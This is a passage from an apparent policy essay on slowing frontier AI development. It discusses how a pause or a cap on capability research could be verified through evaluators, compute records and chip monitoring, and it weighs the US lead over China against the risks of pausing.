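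**Verification.** Amodei relies on embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. These evaluators could notice if a company quietly broke a promise, but only if they could see the relevant records. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's progress, it did not get to finish checking how the company divided its compute between capability and safety. Without that information, evaluators could not verify a cap on capability research. The audited records that Larsen and Dean propose would provide it, and would help with nearly any form of pacing.

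A pause would be simpler to check in one way, because inspectors would only have to establish whether any capability research was happening, not how much. But the same chips would still serve customers and run safety experiments, so inspectors would have to distinguish these uses from capability research. Gan cites research suggesting that compute is detectable, that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training from ordinary use. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. An international pause would also require finding data centres that a government wanted to hide.

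People who think the race can't slow down see these difficulties as a reason not to try. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's idea of a coordinated slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, because it would need agreement among several well-resourced developers in several countries. If nobody could detect cheating, countries that kept their promises would fall behind those that broke them. This is a good argument against relying on promises today, and also a reason to develop better verification tools, as the staff letter requested.

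The Toda Peace Institute thinks that even a coalition of democracies would be too narrow. It proposes a United Nations process that draws on arms control experience and gives a prominent role to the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. This could make the rules more legitimate, but the United States and China would still have to admit inspectors.

**China.** Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks this is enough time for reasonable precautions, and he supports three export-control bills to help preserve the lead. He also welcomes a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. But in September he hoped for an extra year or two, which is at least as long as the lead he describes. American companies could slow down by that much and stay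 ahead only if China slowed down too.

Chinese AI progress might slow somewhat even without an agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. This effect would shrink as Chinese companies caught up.

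The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. If safety takes many years, the United States can't gain enough time alone, so it needs a deal, and a pause would show China that it was serious about one. China might use the pause to catch up, and this risk grows with the length of the pause. If the United States were nine months ahead, a three-month pause that China ignored would still leave the United States about six months ahead, while a two-year pause would probably put it well behind. A short pause with a fixed date for reviewing the negotiations would therefore risk much less than an open-ended one.

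Opponents of slowing down reply that Chinese models anyone can download are already closing the gap, so the United States can't spare even a few months. This objection is strong against a long unilateral pause but much weaker against measures that hardly affect the lead, such as testing models, admitting evaluators or publishing how a company uses its compute. Some safety research may also hardly affect the lead. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, customers could pay for a large increase in safety research with no delay to capability research.
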